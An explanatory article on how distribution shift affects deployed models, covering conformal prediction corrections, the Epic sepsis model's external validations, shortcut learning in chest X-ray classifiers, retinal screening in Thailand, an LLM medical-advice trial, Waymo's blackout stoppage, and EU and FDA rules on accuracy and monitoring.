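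If the shift is a pure covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee by using the importance weights q(x)/p(x) to select the cut-off. Suppose the prediction sets for a road camera miss 6% of the correct labels by day and 46% at night. They miss 10% overall on calibration data that are 90% day images, but 26% if half the images in use are from the night. Weighting raises the cut-off until the miss rate for an equal mix is back to 10%. The method also gives the new input a weight, and if this exceeds a share α of the total, the prediction set includes every possible label. A similar correction exists for label shift. Neither method needs labels from the new distribution, but, as Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, both depend on assumptions about the shift that nobody can verify.

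Adaptive conformal prediction makes no such assumption but needs the correct label after each prediction. It adjusts the target rate of misses as it goes:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − m_t),

where m_t is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels out nine successes, which gives a long-run rate of 10%. The method returns every label when α_t falls to 0 and none when it reaches 1, so α_t cannot drift far outside this range. Adding up the updates shows that over 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is within 0.91 points of 10%, whatever the shift. However, this is only an average over time. Returning every label nine times and an empty set the tenth time would also achieve it.

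### What monitoring can establish without labels

Monitoring without labels can detect changes in the inputs or outputs with a known rate of false alarms, but it cannot show that the model is still accurate. A new grading rule, for example, would change the correct labels without changing any of these results. Only knowledge of the hospital or some labels can support the assumption behind an estimate such as ATC's.

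A small number of labels can give a more accurate estimate than an elaborate method that uses none. If the model's true error rate is 21%, a random sample of 20 labelled films gives an estimate that is off by about 7 points on average. ATC did worse on new kinds of things, where it was off by 11 to 18 points on the two datasets in the table. But a hospital would need roughly 1,700 labelled films to match ATC's average error of 0.8 points on the natural ImageNet shifts. An estimate from unlabelled data can therefore save a lot of work, but it can also be badly wrong, and the hospital needs some labels to check it.

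## Failures in deployed systems and the rules that address them

When a deployed model does worse than its developer reported, distribution shift is only one possible cause. The developer may have tested it against poor labels, the model may have been weak all along, or its users may be unable to act on its output. The cause matters because data from more hospitals can reduce a shift but cannot correct a flawed test.

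### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model.

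Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the 843 patients it detected had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert probably added little for most of the others.

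Epic replied that the hospital had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a low threshold also catches more cases, so it cannot explain why the model missed two thirds of them. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC.

Epic's definition of sepsis may explain more of the gap than the change of hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

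Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital and changed only which predictions counted.

| Predictions that count | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
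| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Shift cannot explain these differences, because the hospital and the patients are the same in every row. Part of the drop may occur because less data is available early in a hospital stay. But an AUC of 0.47 means that before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. With the most generous scoring, the model's AUC exceeded Epic's own range. The comparison is rough because the definitions of sepsis differ, but it suggests that the change of hospital had little effect. To measure that effect properly, someone would have to apply the Michigan scoring to patients from Epic's three original health systems.

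Differences between patients did matter in a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses were more common. As with crowded wheat fields, some of this drop may be because sepsis is harder for any model to recognize in very ill patients.

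The arrival of COVID-19 was a clearer case of shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many healthier patients. Even if those patients had caused no alerts, their absence alone would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the increase came from the 410 additional alerts a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the new alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker.

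### What the second version changed

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses decision trees and lets each hospital train it further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had done this training. The table shows each site's results at the threshold that catches 60% of its sepsis cases.

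| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems, so the new one is clearly better. But nobody tested the new version without local training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from local data rather than the new design.

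The thresholds vary more than the AUCs. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Oregon's alerts are correct more often than MetroHealth's despite Oregon's lower AUC, partly because sepsis is more than three times as common among Oregon's patients.

Several doubts remain. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Their definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt such orders, so the model may have helped create some of the sepsis labels it was credited with predicting. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis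 that develops within 12 hours.

### X-ray models that recognize the hospital

The next two examples are research models that no hospital relied on, but they show how a developer could have released a faulty classifier that had excellent test results. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays.

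A network trained to detect pneumonia on films from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well the network detected pneumonia even at the original hospitals, because recognizing the hospital could help it predict the diagnosis. About 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without, so ranking films by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH films. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each source separately, so that recognizing the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

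To check the cause, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied how much the rate differed between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its original sources. With a tenfold difference, its score on the original sources rose, but its score in Indiana did not. The comparison with Indiana is imprecise because only 39 of its films showed pneumonia. Still, the network was using the hospital as a shortcut to predict pneumonia, which raised its score on test data from the same sources as the training data.

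Developers of early COVID-19 classifiers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, which gave the classifiers an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals.

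The researchers considered whether the label's meaning had changed instead. Many positive training films came from scientific articles, which probably favour cases with visible disease, while the external labels came from laboratory tests. They therefore counted an external film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which makes concept shift an unlikely explanation.

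DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body between positive and negative X-rays. Replacing the marker in one positive X-ray with one from a negative X-ray reduced the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280. They warn that a test at another hospital can miss such shortcuts, because some also work there. For instance, if more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognizes sex from the X-ray will appear partly able to detect the disease at both.

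### Retinal screening in Thailand

A deployed model can also fail by giving no result. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and rejects those it classifies as too poor to grade. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%.

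Distribution shift accounts for part of this. Most of the clinics had no room that nurses could darken to take good photographs, so the images were worse than those from better-equipped sites. But the system was deliberately designed to reject poor images as a safeguard, and it turned away some with slight blur or dark areas that a person could have read. The rest of the problem was in the workflow, where a rejected photograph could mean a trip to a specialist at another hospital and slow internet connections delayed uploads.

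An accuracy score based only on graded photographs leaves out patients whose photographs the system rejects. Suppose a clinic takes one photograph of each of 100 patients, and the system rejects 21 and grades about 95% of the other 79 correctly. Its reported accuracy is 95%, but only about 75 of the 100 patients leave with a correct result.

### Language models with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

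| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group. The same models named a relevant condition almost every time when they were tested without a user, so weak medical knowledge cannot explain the loss in the first column.

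Some of the loss came from a shift in the inputs. When tested alone, the models received a complete written case, whereas people often left out important details. The rest arose after the model had answered, when participants overlooked a correct suggestion or could not tell it from a wrong one. Better handling of incomplete messages would reduce the first problem but not necessarily the second. In the second column, the models also performed poorly on their own. Medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients did not predict the results with real people. The models in the trial are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but a high exam score for a newer model would not show that people get better results with it.

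### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road or pulled over, and some blocked junctions. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that the company suspended its service and resumed it the next evening.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of a large power cut. Sometimes a car requests confirmation before it proceeds, a precaution Waymo introduced in its early days. These checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

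Delays can grow suddenly when the cars send more requests than staff can answer. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour. Delays stay short if the cars send 500, but if they send 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after one hour a new request has to wait 30 minutes.

The dark traffic lights were an unusual input, but Waymo said its cars could usually handle them. The failure came from a fallback that had enough capacity for isolated problems but not for a shift that affected much of the fleet at once. A hospital could have the same problem if it sends uncertain scans to one doctor and then replaces all its scanners.

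This explanation comes from Waymo, which gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with remote staff altogether. An analysis by Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately. Waymo has since begun to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

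### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 15 requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. In particular:

- Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use.
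- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system itself or its surroundings, for instance through backup plans.
- If it continues to learn in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs return as training data.
- It must resist attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with the training data.

Article 15 sets no numerical minimum and leaves most of the detail to technical standards. A stated accuracy would also not have been enough in the Epic case. The company published an AUC, but hospitals also needed to know how it had defined sepsis and which predictions it had counted.

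Other articles deal with shift more directly. Under Article 10, data must reflect the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 requires organizations that use a system to monitor it, and Article 72 requires providers to collect information on its performance after release.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them all (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as lifts, that certain EU safety laws already cover.

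### The FDA's rules on planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A significant change to such a device normally requires a new application, which discourages makers from retraining a model when conditions change. Since a law of 2022, makers can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts:

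1. a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on films from a new scanner
2. a protocol for the data, training, tests and pass marks that each change must meet
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can carry out these changes without another application. The changes may differ between hospitals, so a plan can cover local retraining like that of Epic's second version. Methods such as Tent, which change the model after every batch, would be harder to include because nobody can run a full set of tests before each update.

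Monitoring rules are weaker. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never cause an event that someone would report. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers plan how to monitor performance after release and respond to a decline, but FDA guidance is not binding. The rules also do not cover all clinical software. As quoted in Healthcare Innovation, the 2021 Michigan study attributed the spread of sepsis models across hundreds of hospitals to "loose federal regulations" and easy installation.

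### What local validation adds and costs

A test before release measures one version of a model with particular inputs, labels and users. In these cases, the result stopped being a good guide to performance when any of them changed. Sometimes the change was quick. For example, the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled within three weeks of the first COVID-19 cases. A single test can therefore justify using a model only under similar conditions and for a limited time.

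Local validation means testing a model again at the site where it will be used. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* recommends it after finding that Epic's prediction tools had lower and much more variable AUCs in independent studies than in the company's own reports.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. Staff matched the inputs of the second version of Epic's sepsis model to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored patients without showing clinicians the results, so its alerts could not influence the labels used to evaluate it.

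The silent test covered 198,494 encounters and produced results that a hospital could not have learned from Epic's figures. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. It varied almost as much as it had across the four health systems in the earlier study, so a hospital has to choose its definition before it can interpret the score. Under the definition used in training, a threshold of 9 identified 82% of cases, and clinicians would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

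The work took 20 months from the first training record to the end of the silent test. It also required specialists to write database queries for each definition and check them against patient records. Large hospital groups have the resources for this, but small hospitals face the further difficulty of having few cases to test on. To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly 370 patients with sepsis. If 1.8% of its patients develop sepsis, as in the MetroHealth data, it needs about 20,500 encounters. MetroHealth has that many in less than three months, while a hospital with 1,000 a month would need about 20 months.

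The two smallest hospitals in the Boston study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. Even with their data combined, a measured detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Small hospitals could pool their data with similar ones, but the result would again be an average that might not hold at each hospital.

Validation also becomes harder to repeat once a model is in use. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model with the alerts hidden from clinicians, but the four health systems already depended on them for patient care. A hospital can therefore test a model most cleanly before it switches the alerts on. Later checks have to allow for the model's effect on treatment, and they are needed most after a change such as a new scanner, a new patient group or a software update.
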